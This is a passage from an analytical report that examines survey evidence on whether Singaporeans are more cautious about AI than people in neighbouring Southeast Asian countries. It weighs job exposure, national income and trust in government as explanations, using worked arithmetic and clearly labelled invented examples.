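Singapore is near the worried end in both surveys that included it, but the other countries rank quite differently in the two. Filipinos are the most worried in Milieu Insight's survey but the second most secure in ADP's. Vietnamese are the least worried in Milieu Insight's survey but the second least secure in ADP's. If the five countries in both surveys are ranked from most to least worried in Milieu Insight's and from least to most secure about their jobs in ADP's, the rank correlation is zero, on a scale from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Five countries are too few to conclude much from this figure, but two good measures of the same fear should agree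 better than that.

Pew Research Center asked people in 37 countries about AI's effects on the whole economy, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality. Hindustan Times' *Is AI a 'first world problem' right now?* split Pew's countries by income and found that people in the high-income group were more apprehensive, including about job losses. Gallup International had found the opposite when it asked people about their own jobs.

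Both results can be true if people in rich countries expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. The American polling company Gallup heard this view when it tested survey questions in four countries in late 2025. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, quote a participant in Britain who was not personally worried but did worry about people early in their careers. People in Pew's high-income countries have also heard more about AI, according to Hindustan Times, so some people in poorer countries may be calm because they have not thought about it.

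Some evidence also suggests that Singaporeans are hopeful about work. ISCA lists Singapore with China, Indonesia and Thailand among the countries where people have relatively positive expectations of AI's effect on jobs, including their own. Singaporeans can be more hopeful than most of the world and still feel less secure than Thais or Filipinos.

On jobs, the evidence that Singaporeans are more cautious than their neighbours is strongest in the comparison with Vietnam, where Milieu Insight found a 15-point difference. It is weaker for Indonesia, Thailand and Malaysia, because Milieu Insight found only small gaps and ADP's question was not about AI. The claim is doubtful for the Philippines. Filipinos are at least as likely as Singaporeans to name job loss as a concern, and no country scored higher than the Philippines in the one survey with a direct question about being replaced.

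### Whether AI will mostly help or harm

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissioned Gallup to ask a much broader question for its World Risk Poll. In 2019 and 2021, Gallup asked people by telephone and in person whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. Both rounds came before ChatGPT, so the results are a poor guide to what Singaporeans or Indonesians think now.

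In a 2026 survey supported by Microsoft, Gallup asked a similar question. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* gives results for the first 37 countries, with at least 1,000 interviews in each. More than 90% of Vietnamese believed that AI would mostly make daily life better, as did more than two-thirds of Singaporeans. Reporters seldom use "more than two-thirds" for anything above 75%, so Singapore is probably at least 15 points behind Vietnam. That gap is well beyond the margins of error, which range from 2.2 to 4.9 points for a single country. In the United States, only 36% considered AI mostly helpful.

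Singaporeans are thus less hopeful than the Vietnamese, who are much poorer, and far more hopeful than Americans. This fits both the claim under test and the Business Times column that called Singaporeans optimists. But Vietnam is the only neighbour for which Cave gives a figure, and it is the most enthusiastic of the six countries in several surveys. The gap between Singapore and Malaysia or Thailand could well be smaller.

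Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup asks people whether they have heard of AI and skips the attitude questions for those who have not. The 90% figure for Vietnam is therefore probably a share of the Vietnamese who know about AI, not of all adults. If those who have never heard of it are mostly older and rural, online panels tend to miss them too.

Gallup's figures on daily use also cast doubt on ADP's comparison of Vietnam and Singapore. In 2026, 12% of Gallup's Vietnamese respondents used AI every day, whereas ADP had found a year earlier that 36% of Vietnamese workers used generative AI nearly every day. The two surveys are much closer in Singapore, where ADP's figure is 23% and Gallup's is somewhat higher, since Cave puts Singapore above the American figure of 23%. ADP interviewed only people with jobs, which would explain some of the difference in Vietnam, but the same restriction had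 no such effect in Singapore. ADP's Vietnamese respondents are probably much keener users than the Vietnamese workforce as a whole, which would exaggerate the gap in optimism about AI at work.

The British research firm Public First found a similar order in 2026, when it asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam, whether AI would make society better or worse. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. The United States and Canada were the most negative, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Singapore and Indonesia must therefore be among the six countries in between, both less positive than Vietnam, but their order relative to each other is unknown.

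### Extinction and loss of control

No published survey appears to have asked Singaporeans and their neighbours the same question about human extinction or loss of control over AI and reported the results by country. Public First's 15-country poll comes closest. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears it recorded, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". But GZERO Media reports these fears only for the 15 countries together, so its report doesn't show whether they are as common in Indonesia as in Singapore, or whether they come mostly from North America and Europe.

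Public First has asked about extinction more directly in the West. In September 2026 it polled more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain for the news outlet Politico. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, says that between 55% and 65% in each country thought the destruction of humanity by AI was almost inevitable or at least a moderate risk. On average, 12% thought it almost inevitable. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent.

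Some evidence shows which harms from AI come to people's minds, but it covers only Singapore. In May 2024, RSIS asked 1,014 residents to list ways AI would be used to cause harm, and sorted the 1,016 answers into categories. Scams, cybercrime and other threats to cybersecurity made up 46.3% of the answers, and social effects such as overreliance, job loss and misinformation made up 33.3%. RSIS had no separate category for extinction or loss of control. A few such answers may be among the 7.6% about compromised AI systems or the 6.8% about military use, but they cannot have been common.

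Singaporeans may still have considered a catastrophe possible. An open question records what people think of first, and a person who would rate extinction a moderate risk if asked about it may still answer "scams". The question also asked how people will use AI to cause harm, which steers respondents towards criminals and away from systems that escape human control. The survey is more than two years old. Even so, nothing in it suggests that ordinary Singaporeans shared the concerns of frontier safety researchers at the time.

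The Ipsos question about nervousness cannot fill the gap, because people are nervous about AI for many different reasons. When Gallup tested a question about whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried, one South African participant said he was proud of using ChatGPT for his business, uneasy about job losses in his country and afraid that AI would kill us because it knows our weaknesses. A survey that allowed only one answer would not have captured this mix of feelings. Gallup interviewed only 48 people in these tests, so the results cannot show how common each fear is, but they do show that people may say they are "worried" about AI when they mean losing jobs, human extinction or both.

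A country where a smaller share of people are nervous about AI could even have a larger share who fear catastrophe. In 2026, 58% of Singaporeans and 43% of Indonesians told Ipsos that AI products made them nervous. If one in ten of the nervous Singaporeans and one in five of the nervous Indonesians had a catastrophe in mind, 5.8% of Singaporeans and 8.6% of Indonesians would be nervous for that reason. The fractions one in ten and one in five are invented, but no survey rules them out.

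Opinion may also have changed since most of these interviews. Edward Lim, who runs the Vietnam operations of a start-up programme linked to the National University of Singapore, suggested to Cave in September 2026 that concern was growing in Singapore as news spread of AI agents "going rogue". He thought people in Vietnam were mostly excited. This is one man's impression, but the Ipsos, Milieu Insight, ADP and RSIS interviews had all ended by early April 2026, too early to show any change over the summer.

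## Whether income explains the difference

Income could explain the difference through the jobs people do. A larger share of people in rich countries write, calculate, code or deal with customers at a desk, rather than farm, cook, sell or drive. Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, is much better at desk work than at manual work. A larger share of people in rich countries therefore hold jobs that AI could take over, and if they realise this, more of them should be uneasy about AI.

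Any of these steps could fail. AI may help office workers more often than it replaces them, and people may not connect the technology with their own jobs.

### How many jobs AI could take over

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. The gap is much smaller for jobs that AI would complement, meaning that the worker stays and gets more done. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) puts this share at 16.2% in developing countries and 18.7% in high-income ones. AI could therefore complement 3.6 jobs for every one it could automate in developing countries, compared with 1.3 in high-income countries.

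Researchers produce such estimates by listing the tasks in each occupation and asking experts or a language model how much of each task AI could do. They then count how many people work in each occupation. The World Bank warns that the method measures what AI could do, not how much people use it. The method also relies on descriptions of today's tasks and on some subjective judgement. The 14.2% is therefore not a forecast of job losses.

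These figures are averages for groups of countries, so those for Singapore and its neighbours have to be inferred. Singapore is probably above the high-income average, because 86% of its workers are in services and it has a large finance industry. Malaysia is probably well above 4.5%, because that average includes much poorer farming countries.

There is some evidence that AI has begun to displace workers, mainly in rich countries. After the release of ChatGPT, employers in high-income countries advertised fewer jobs that AI can easily do, according to a study, cited by the World Bank, of online job advertisements in 84 economies. The effect elsewhere was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The World Bank treats these findings as tentative because online advertisements are a poor guide to the labour market in countries where most people work for themselves or in very small firms.

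Even so, the difference in automatable jobs is too small to change a national poll much by itself. If 14.2% of Singaporeans hold such jobs and all of them are nervous about AI, then 51% of other Singaporeans must be nervous to produce the 58% that Ipsos found. At the same rates, in a country where only 4.5% held automatable jobs, the national figure would be 4.5 + 0.955 × 51, or about 53%. This extreme assumption produces a gap of only 5 points, while the measured gap between Singapore and Indonesia is 15.

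Jobs can explain the rest of the difference only if people whose own work is safe worry too, as the Philippines shows they can. Its outsourcing industry, which the World Bank considers vulnerable to AI, employs about 1.3 million of the country's 116 million people. Yet at least 61% of Filipinos told Gallup International that they worried about AI replacing them.

In poorer countries, the workers exposed to AI are also the ones pollsters are most likely to reach. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reporting on a background study for the World Bank, describes the automatable jobs in these countries as often formal, better-quality service jobs held by people who are already online. These people probably make up a far larger share of an online panel in Jakarta or Bangkok than of the workforce, so the Singaporeans and Indonesians whom Ipsos interviewed differ less in exposure than their countries do.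 This makes exposure a weaker explanation for the difference in their answers.

### What people in poorer countries stand to gain

People in poorer countries may also be more hopeful about AI because it could offer them services they have never had. The columnist in The Business Times quotes the economist Michael Spence, who thinks people in emerging economies have recently seen digital technology solve real problems, for example by giving hundreds of millions of Indians a bank account or digital wallet. People in rich countries saw similar improvements decades ago and have less reason to expect more.

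This is plausible for individuals, but national economic forecasts suggest the opposite. The World Bank expects AI to raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones, mostly because businesses in advanced economies are adopting it faster. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth during the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. If people judged AI by its expected effect on national growth, those in rich countries should be more enthusiastic about it.

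There is also evidence against the columnist's other suggestion, that familiarity with information technology makes people wary. People in advanced economies report less training in AI and a poorer understanding of it than people in emerging economies do, according to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*.

### Rich and poor countries around the world

The most quoted evidence for the income explanation is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. In advanced economies 39% of people trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country in the study, according to a chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) that lists all 47. The results can therefore be used to compare Singaporeans with Australians or Indians, but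 not with Malaysians, Thais or Indonesians.

Stanford HAI counts the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the emerging economies where people use AI most at work and trust it most, although the World Bank classes both as high-income. The high trust in these two countries adds to the 18-point gap but is evidence against income as its cause.

The survey also seems to have reached unusually keen AI users in emerging economies. More than 80% of the employees surveyed in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. The World Bank estimates from website traffic that fewer than 6% of internet users in middle-income countries used ChatGPT in April 2025, against nearly 25% in high-income ones. The survey and the World Bank's estimate are not equivalent measures, since ChatGPT is only one product and the World Bank's method misses much of the use in China, but the gap between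 them is large. The differences between countries remained after the researchers allowed for age and education, so they are not simply due to respondents in poorer countries being young graduates. But those respondents could still have been keener on technology than other young graduates.

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, which included Indonesia but not Singapore, shows a similar overall pattern, with some large exceptions. The World Bank, using Pew's data, notes that people in Brazil and Argentina are about as concerned as Americans and Europeans, while Nigerians and Indians are among the least concerned in the poorer countries. It concludes that attitudes depend on a country's context and "not only its income level". Brazil is slightly poorer than Malaysia, so an income like Malaysia's evidently does not guarantee low concern about AI. Israel and South Korea are exceptions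 among rich countries. According to The Business Times, they were the only two countries in the survey where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

Ipsos (2026) also doubts that the important division is between emerging and established economies. It suggests that opinion depends more on whether people want to protect the status quo. Income could still have an indirect effect, because comfortable people have more reason to protect it.

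### Singapore and other rich countries

If income determined opinion, Singaporeans would feel about AI much as people in other rich countries do. The table gives results from the 2026 Ipsos Monitor, in percentages except for net excitement. The Australian and New Zealand figures come from Ipsos' comparison of Asia-Pacific countries (2026), the British ones from Ipsos' *The British reserve*, and the Japanese ones from PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026).

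| | Excited | Nervous | Net excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 61 | 58 | +3 |
| Japan | 47 | 31 | +16 |
| New Zealand | 40 | 65 | −25 |
| Australia | 36 | 67 | −31 |
| United States | 33 | 64 | −31 |
| Britain | 29 | 62 | −33 |

Singaporeans are more excited about AI than people in any of the other five countries, by margins ranging from 14 points over Japan to 32 points over Britain. South Koreans are even more excited, at 74%, close to the figures for Thailand and Indonesia.

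The differences in nervousness are smaller, except with Japan. If Ipsos interviewed at least 500 people in each country, the margin of error for a difference is about 6 points. Australians are therefore clearly more nervous than Singaporeans, New Zealanders probably are, and the 4-point gap with Britain could be due to chance. Income alone does not easily explain why Singaporeans are nearly as nervous as the British but twice as likely to be excited.

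Japan poses a different problem for the income explanation. It is several times richer than Thailand but has the same net excitement, +16. Only 31% of Japanese are nervous about AI, half the Thai figure, perhaps partly because the Japanese seldom agree with survey statements. The shares who are excited and nervous add up to 78%, so at least 22% agreed with neither statement. But this habit, like the habit of agreeing, pulls the net score towards zero, so it can't explain why more Japanese are excited than nervous when the opposite is true of Australians.

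### Incomes within Southeast Asia

Excitement about AI is closely related to income in the four Southeast Asian countries that Ipsos polls, and tends to be lower in the richer ones. Proportional differences in income are more informative here than dollar amounts, because an extra $5,000 a year would double the average Indonesian's income but add only 7% to the average Singaporean's. On that basis, a straight line fitted to the 2026 results shows excitement falling by about 4 percentage points each time income per head doubles. The line predicts 61% in Singapore, 72% in Malaysia, 75% in Thailand and 77% in Indonesia, and Ipsos found 61%, 71%, 77% and 76% respectively.

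If the line described a general effect of income, it would also fit other rich countries. Australia and New Zealand are poorer per head than Singapore, so their people should be slightly more excited than Singaporeans, but they are 25 and 21 points less excited. Either income has a different effect in Southeast Asia or, more likely, something else that differs between Singapore and its neighbours accounts for at least part of the close fit. Four data points also often fall near a straight line by chance.

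Nervousness does not follow income even within the region. Thais earn less than a tenth of what Singaporeans do and are at least as nervous. Malaysians, with incomes between the two, are less nervous than Thais.

Thais are also far more nervous than Indonesians, at 61% against 43%, probably because of something other than income or the share of service jobs. Thais earn about 45% more and have nearly the same share of work in services, so this gap, taken alone, favours income over job exposure. But if higher income went with more nervousness, Singaporeans, who earn about ten times as much as Thais, should be more nervous than Thais, and they are not.

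### Richer and poorer people in the same country

Evidence about individuals seems to contradict the income explanation. Ipsos found that people with high incomes were the least nervous about AI. They also seem to get more from it. Ipsos found that 70% of higher-income workers say AI has saved them time, a larger share than among workers in middle- and low-income households, according to the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation.

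The same is broadly true in Singapore. *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in Singapore* (Cayabyab and Trajano, 2026) analysed the RSIS survey of May 2024. Singaporeans with higher incomes knew more about AI, used it more often and gave stronger support to both researching and regulating it. However, age was the strongest predictor of support for regulation, with older people more in favour.

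These results rule out the idea that having more money makes a person wary of AI, but job exposure could still have an effect, because the best-paid people are not necessarily the most exposed. The World Bank reports that displacement in rich countries has so far affected groups such as clerical workers, software developers and graduates in their first jobs. A senior manager may earn far more than any of them and use AI for work she used to give to a junior.

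They also do not rule out an effect of living in a rich country. A relationship between countries can be the opposite of the relationship between people within them, as an invented example shows. In the example, a high earner is anyone who makes more than $30,000 a year.

| | Poorer country | Richer country |
|---|---|---|
| High earners, share of adults | 20% | 60% |
| High earners who are nervous | 30% | 55% |
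| Other adults who are nervous | 45% | 70% |
| All adults who are nervous | 42% | 61% |

In both countries, the share of people who are nervous is 15 points lower among high earners than among everyone else, but the overall share is higher in the richer country (61%) than in the poorer one (42%). In the poorer country, high earners make up 20% of people, and 30% of them are nervous, compared with 45% of everyone else (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 45 = 42). In the richer country, high earners make up 60% of people, and 55% of them are nervous, compared with 70% of everyone else (0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 70 = 61).

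The reversal happens because two effects oppose each other. If the poorer country had 60% high earners and nothing else changed, the share of its people who are nervous would fall by 6 points, from 42% to 36%. But living in the richer country adds 25 points to that share among both high and low earners, which leaves a net difference of 19 points. The 25 points might reflect a job market where everyone knows somebody who has lost office work to AI. They might equally come from frightening news coverage or distrust of the government, neither of which has to do with income.

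The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from the averages of groups. The reverse inference is also a mistake. The fact that rich Singaporeans are relaxed about the risks of AI cannot show that Singapore's wealth makes the country relaxed about them.

### Why four countries are too few

Singapore differs from its neighbours in more than income. Its people are older and better educated, they all live in a city, a much larger share of them have office jobs, and English is the main language of work and schooling. Any of these differences could lower excitement about AI, and their effects are hard to separate from that of income.

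Four countries are too few to separate these influences. A model with a starting level and separate effects for income, education and type of work has four unknowns, so it will normally fit four national results perfectly, even if none of the three has any real effect. Adding language gives more unknowns than results, and infinitely many combinations then fit equally well. Income could explain all of the 10-point gap in excitement between Singapore and Malaysia, income and education could each explain half, or education could have a larger effect that income partly offsets. Extra years of the Monitor do not help much, because the countries differ in nearly the same ways every year.

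Of these influences, age is the one whose possible effect is easiest to estimate. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that, across the 32 countries, people under 35 are both the most excited about AI (56%, against 51% for all ages) and the most nervous (52%, against 50%). If about a third of respondents are under 35, then about 48.5% of older respondents are excited, 7.5 points fewer than among the young. If Singapore's sample had 20 percentage points fewer young adults than Indonesia's, its excitement would be lower by 0.2 × 7.5, or 1.5 points, which is a tenth of the actual gap. The same age difference would make Singapore slightly less nervous than Indonesia, but Singapore is much more nervous.

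The effect of language is harder to assess. The four English-speaking countries compared with Singapore are all more nervous about AI than the Ipsos average. Singaporeans may pick up some of the same worries if news and online arguments about AI from those countries reach them more easily than they reach Thais or Indonesians. But Thais are as nervous as Singaporeans without this influence, so English is not necessary for a high level of nervousness.

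Individual responses would help more than further national averages. Ipsos interviewed about 23,500 people for the 2026 Monitor. With data on their incomes, ages, education and occupations, an analyst could compare similar people in different countries, such as 40-year-old accountants in Singapore and Kuala Lumpur. If they were equally excited about AI, the national gap would come from the different mix of people in each country. If the Singaporeans were still less excited, the cause would more likely be something about living in Singapore.

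## Whether trust in government and state capacity explain the difference

People may fear AI less if they expect their government to limit the damage. An office worker has less to worry about if she thinks the state will pay for her retraining, support her between jobs and punish companies that misuse AI.

The August 2026 column in The Business Times makes this argument most clearly. The columnist accepts that AI could automate more jobs in rich countries, but thinks this explains only part of the difference in opinion. The columnist argues that Singaporeans trust their government to manage the disruption through retraining, regulation and financial support, while Americans and the French don't trust theirs to do so. On this view, if two rich countries had equally exposed jobs, the one with the weaker safety net and less trusted institutions would be more anxious. The columnist therefore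 advises Western governments to prove that they can manage the change instead of reassuring people about the technology. *Trust in AI*, by the Singapore polling company Blackbox Research, makes a related case for Southeast Asia, recommending that governments communicate and regulate more proactively.

The argument runs together trust and capacity, although people can trust a weak government or doubt a strong one.

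### Trust in the four countries

In 2025 Ipsos asked people in 30 countries whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. The table shows their answers, as listed by Stanford HAI, and the shares in the same poll who were nervous and who were excited about AI products. All figures are percentages.

| | Trust own government to regulate AI | Nervous | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81 | 58 | 67 |
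| Indonesia | 76 | 43 | 80 |
| Malaysia | 73 | 55 | 77 |
| Thailand | 70 | 58 | 79 |
| 30-country average | 54 | 53 | 52 |

The four Southeast Asian countries scored highest. The United States scored lowest, at 31%, just below Japan (32%), and Britain, France and Australia were all below the average.

These appear to be the latest comparable figures. Ipsos' summary of its 2026 Asian results covers trust in AI tools but not trust in governments to regulate AI, which is evidently a separate matter. Majorities in every Asia-Pacific market said that they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, including 76% in Indonesia and 72% in Malaysia.

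Singapore leads Thailand by 11 points and Malaysia by 8. With about 500 people surveyed per country, the margins of error on these leads are a little over 5 points, so Singapore's 5-point lead over Indonesia could be due to chance.

Differences in trust this small cannot explain much about opinion within the region. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose that in every country people who trust their government are 30 percentage points more likely to be excited about AI than people who do not. Singapore's lead in trust of 5 to 11 points would then make the share of people excited about AI 1.5 to 3.3 points higher there than in its neighbours. In 2025 the share was 10 to 13 points lower.

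Trust could explain more of the difference between Singapore and the West. By the same calculation, Singapore's 50-point lead over the United States in trust would produce a 15-point difference in excitement, about half the actual difference of 28 points in 2026.

Trust in government does line up with nervousness among the three neighbours. Indonesians are the most trusting and the least nervous, and Thais are the least trusting and the most nervous. But the gap between those two countries is 6 points in trust and 15 in nervousness. Even if everyone in both countries who trusted the government were calm and everyone else were nervous, trust could account for only 6 of those 15 points. It could explain more only if living among trusting people also calmed those who did not trust the government themselves.

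Some rich countries also fit the argument badly. Trust is almost equal in Japan and America, but in 2026 the Japanese were about half as likely as Americans to be nervous about AI. Trust was 46% in both Australia and South Korea in 2025, yet a year later South Koreans were about twice as likely as Australians to be excited about AI. Switzerland, which the columnist lists among the optimistic rich countries, was only one point above the world average for trust. High trust may help make a public optimistic, but South Koreans are enthusiastic without it.

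Cause and effect could also run the other way. People who like AI may see little in it that needs regulating, and so find it easy to believe that their government will regulate it well. National averages are not enough to tell this explanation from the columnist's.

### What the governments can do

The World Bank's government effectiveness indicator is the usual measure of state capacity. It combines many surveys and expert assessments of the quality of public services, the civil service's independence from political pressure, and how well a government makes and carries out policy. Singapore has ranked at or near the top worldwide for years. Malaysia is well above the middle, and Indonesia, Thailand, Vietnam and the Philippines are closer to it. The British consultancy Oxford Insights ranked Singapore second in the world in its 2024 index of how ready governments are to use AI. Malaysia ranked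 next among the six countries, but far behind.

Singapore's spending and training programmes also suggest strong state capacity. According to the International Science Council's *Singapore AI* (2026), AI is a central part of a national research plan with a budget of S$25 billion for all fields, and the government is adding 800 training places and 500 company projects. Singapore also trains officials and others in Cambodia, Laos and Vietnam.

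Capacity therefore varies far more across the region than trust does. If people judged their governments mainly by ability, Thais and Indonesians would trust theirs much less than Singaporeans do, but they trust them only slightly less. Their answers to Ipsos probably also reflect approval of the current leaders, a belief that officials mean well, or something similar. The question used the word "responsibly", which is about intentions as much as skill.

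State capacity does not predict where people are calmer about AI either. Singapore has by far the most capable government of the four countries, but its people are 15 points more nervous than Indonesians. Malaysia's government is the next most capable, and Malaysians are also more nervous than Indonesians.

A survey by the public relations firm Edelman suggests that some Singaporeans trust their government but doubt that its regulators understand new technology. According to Mothership's *77% of S'poreans trust government to do what is right* (2024), 77% trusted the government to do what is right, while 50% thought regulators did not understand emerging technologies well enough to regulate them effectively, compared with 59% worldwide. If the same people answered both questions, at least 27% of Singaporeans held both views. TODAY's *Over half in S'pore say society, technology changing too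 fast* (2024) reports that 24% thought society manages innovation well and 28% thought it does so poorly. Edelman did the interviews in November 2023, so opinion of the regulators may have improved since.

The share who trust the government on AI also depends heavily on the question. In 2025 the research company Forrester found that 41% of Singaporeans trusted the national government to manage AI risks, half the Ipsos figure for regulation in the same year. FutureCIO's *Forrester finds gaps in AI knowledge and trust in Singapore* reports that the government still came first among the institutions in the survey. Both companies surveyed online adults, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain the 40-point gap. "Managing risks" may sound harder than "regulating responsibly", or Forrester may have offered a middle answer that many people chose.

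A capable state might even make people more nervous by introducing new technology faster, but there is little sign that the pace of change is unusually hard on Singaporeans. Blackbox Research's *SensingSG Q2 2026 Special Report* (2026), which draws on interviews with 1,533 citizens and permanent residents in July, found that three in four experienced some technology fatigue and 35% felt pressure to keep up with AI-driven automation. However, in a 2026 survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, 45% of workers in Singapore found the amount and speed of change at work difficult to manage, only slightly above the 42% worldwide.

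### Trust at home and distrust abroad

The columnist's direct evidence about Singaporeans comes largely from the RSIS survey of May 2024. A polling company sent the questionnaire to its online panel, whose members earned points they could exchange for shopping vouchers. RSIS kept 1,014 of the 1,200 responses and weighted them by ethnic group to match the population. People aged 59 to 77 made up only 12.8% of the sample, which is low for an ageing country. This age group is the keenest on regulation, so the survey may understate overall support for it.

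About 65% of respondents agreed that people will use AI for good, and 51% that people will use it to cause harm, so at least 16% must have agreed with both. Respondents were less sure whether AI can be trusted ethically, with 38% neither agreeing nor disagreeing and about the same share somewhat agreeing.

RSIS suggests that fear of AI probably comes from a lack of knowledge, but its own results give some reason to doubt this. Education was the factor most closely associated with recognising AI's potential for harm, and people with advanced degrees recognised it most. Perhaps people who know little about AI feel a vague unease, while people who know more have specific concerns. If so, better education would reduce the unease but increase the specific concerns.

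RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) reports that respondents supported the use, development and regulation of AI. They trusted the national government, local universities and the Singapore military to oversee AI, and had little confidence in international organisations, the United States or China. Pew Research Center found a similar pattern in 25 countries in 2025, where people tended to trust their own country most to regulate AI. Singapore is therefore not unusual in distrusting the United States and China on this.

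The columnist goes further than RSIS and treats trust in domestic institutions as the reason Singaporeans support AI. Showing this would require evidence that people who trust the government are more likely to support AI. Cayabyab and Trajano used the same survey to study what kinds of people support AI, but the predictors they report do not include trust in government. The strongest new predictor was what they call ethical engagement, a score based on how much people say they think about right and wrong in everyday decisions. People with high scores were more supportive of AI's use and development, and especially of its regulation, so support for regulation did not go with opposition to AI.

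The survey also covers only Singapore, so it can suggest why Singaporeans are relatively keen on AI for a rich country, but not why they are less keen than Malaysians.

### Why trusting people are nervous

In 2025, 81% of Singaporeans trusted the government to regulate AI and 58% were nervous about AI products. At least 39% must therefore have been nervous and also trusted the government, which is at least two-thirds of those who were nervous. The Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants calls this combination "the Singapore enigma" and concludes that unease about AI need not mean distrust of the institutions that oversee it.

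Singapore is not alone in combining high trust in government on AI with high nervousness about the technology. Thais were exactly as nervous as Singaporeans in 2025, and 70% of them trusted their government on AI. Indonesia is the only one of the four countries where high trust goes with low nervousness. Still, if trust calms people, Singapore's very high trust should have had more effect.

Part of the answer may be that one Ipsos question is about government and the other is about products and services, which mostly come from companies. In a survey by the software company Qualtrics, only 40% of Singaporeans trusted companies to use AI responsibly, according to Campaign Asia's *Singapore's AI optimism highest globally but AI-powered customer service is failing*. The difference between government and business is much smaller worldwide. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present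 Mixed Signals for Brands* found that 54% trusted their government to regulate AI and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their data. It is plausible that Singaporeans trust their government more than companies on AI, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the Qualtrics and Ipsos questions differ.

Many of the companies are also foreign. A Singaporean may think highly of her own regulators and still doubt that they can control a chatbot designed in California or a fraudster abroad. Online scams, for example, worried 74% of Forrester's respondents in Singapore, while 24% considered AI a serious threat to society. But Indonesians and Malaysians also rely heavily on foreign AI, so this better explains how trust and nervousness can coexist than why Singaporeans are more nervous than Indonesians.

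EY (2026), another consulting firm, offers an explanation that does distinguish Singapore. It attributes the country's cautious adoption of AI to "significantly higher" expectations of trust, governance and value. People used to reliable public services may be quicker to notice when a new technology falls short. EY's figures, as reported by TechNode Global, are at least consistent with this:

| Concern | Singapore | Worldwide |
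|---|---|---|
| Being unable to tell what is real from what AI generated | 79% | 73% |
| Someone hacking or breaching AI systems | 76% | 66% |
| Organisations failing to hold themselves accountable for harmful uses | 71% | 59% |
| Organisations failing to protect personal data | 70% | 62% |

The largest gap is on accountability, as one would expect if Singaporeans held governance to higher standards. But nervousness about AI would also raise all four figures. EY compares Singapore with a world average, not with its neighbours. It also sells advice on managing AI, so it has an interest in finding that customers want better governance.

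Fear may also increase trust in government, because people who feel threatened have more reason to rely on whoever can protect them. Trust in Singapore's government rose during the Covid-19 pandemic. *More than a Feeling* (2025), an article in Ethos, the journal of the government's Civil Service College, reports levels of 70% in 2019, 76% in 2022 and 77% in 2024. But a capable response to the pandemic could also explain the rise, and nobody appears to have tested whether worry about AI increases trust.

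The best-supported explanation is that Singaporeans trust the government to make rules for AI but are less sure that it can protect their jobs. Ipsos found in 2026 that concern about the wider job market was much stronger in Singapore and South Korea than in China, India or Thailand.

### Doubts about protection at work

On 23 August 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong promised in the National Day Rally, his main annual policy speech, that the government would retrain affected workers and help them into new roles. The Singapore news site AsiaOne polled 1,258 people about the speech between 25 August and 7 September. *Nearly 5 in 10 uncertain that workers will be protected* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that 47% were only slightly confident, or not confident at all, that the government could protect workers and manage job disruption from new technologies. Doubt was above average among people aged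 25 to 54, the unemployed, and those earning at least S$8,000 a month.

AsiaOne polled its own audience, which may differ from the population. It also counted slight confidence as uncertainty, so the 47% includes some people who expect the government to achieve something. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Singaporeans are calm because they expect the state to protect their jobs.

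Workers in Singapore have also become less confident about their job security. In PwC's surveys, the share who were at least moderately confident about it over the next 12 months fell from 84% in 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 69% in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Singapore workers embrace AI faster than global peers* (2026). The worldwide share hardly changed, at 84%, 85% and 84%. PwC interviewed 1,000 workers in Singapore in May and June 2026. If its earlier samples were about as large, chance could explain the latest 3-point fall but not the 15-point fall since 2024, most of which happened between 2024 and 2025.

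AI is only one possible cause. In Singapore, 60% of workers considered economic volatility a moderate or major threat to their job security, while 53% said the same of AI taking on more tasks. But the figure for AI was 9 points above the worldwide figure, compared with 3 points for volatility, so AI may help explain why Singapore differs from other countries. Workers who used generative AI every day were more confident (75%) than those who had not used AI at work in the past year (61%). Using AI may reassure people, or daily users may have better jobs.

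PwC also found that 65% of workers in Singapore had access to the learning resources they needed, against 70% worldwide. ADP's survey a year earlier found a similar weakness, with few workers in Singapore strongly agreeing that their employer invested in their skills. Even if the government runs good training programmes, workers may not feel well trained.

Blackbox Research asked about both sides of the question, the help available and whether it is enough. The July 2026 results, in percentages of those who agreed, were as follows:

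| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Older workers will be left behind | 72 |
| Companies will benefit more than employees | 71 |
| Upskilling can help workers adjust | 70 |
| Relevant training is available | 66 |
| I trust the government to support the transition | 64 |
| Existing measures are insufficient | 61 |

At least 25% of respondents must have both trusted the government to support workers and thought its measures insufficient. These respondents seem to have been confident that the government would do more rather than satisfied with what it had done, so they still had plenty to be nervous about in the meantime.

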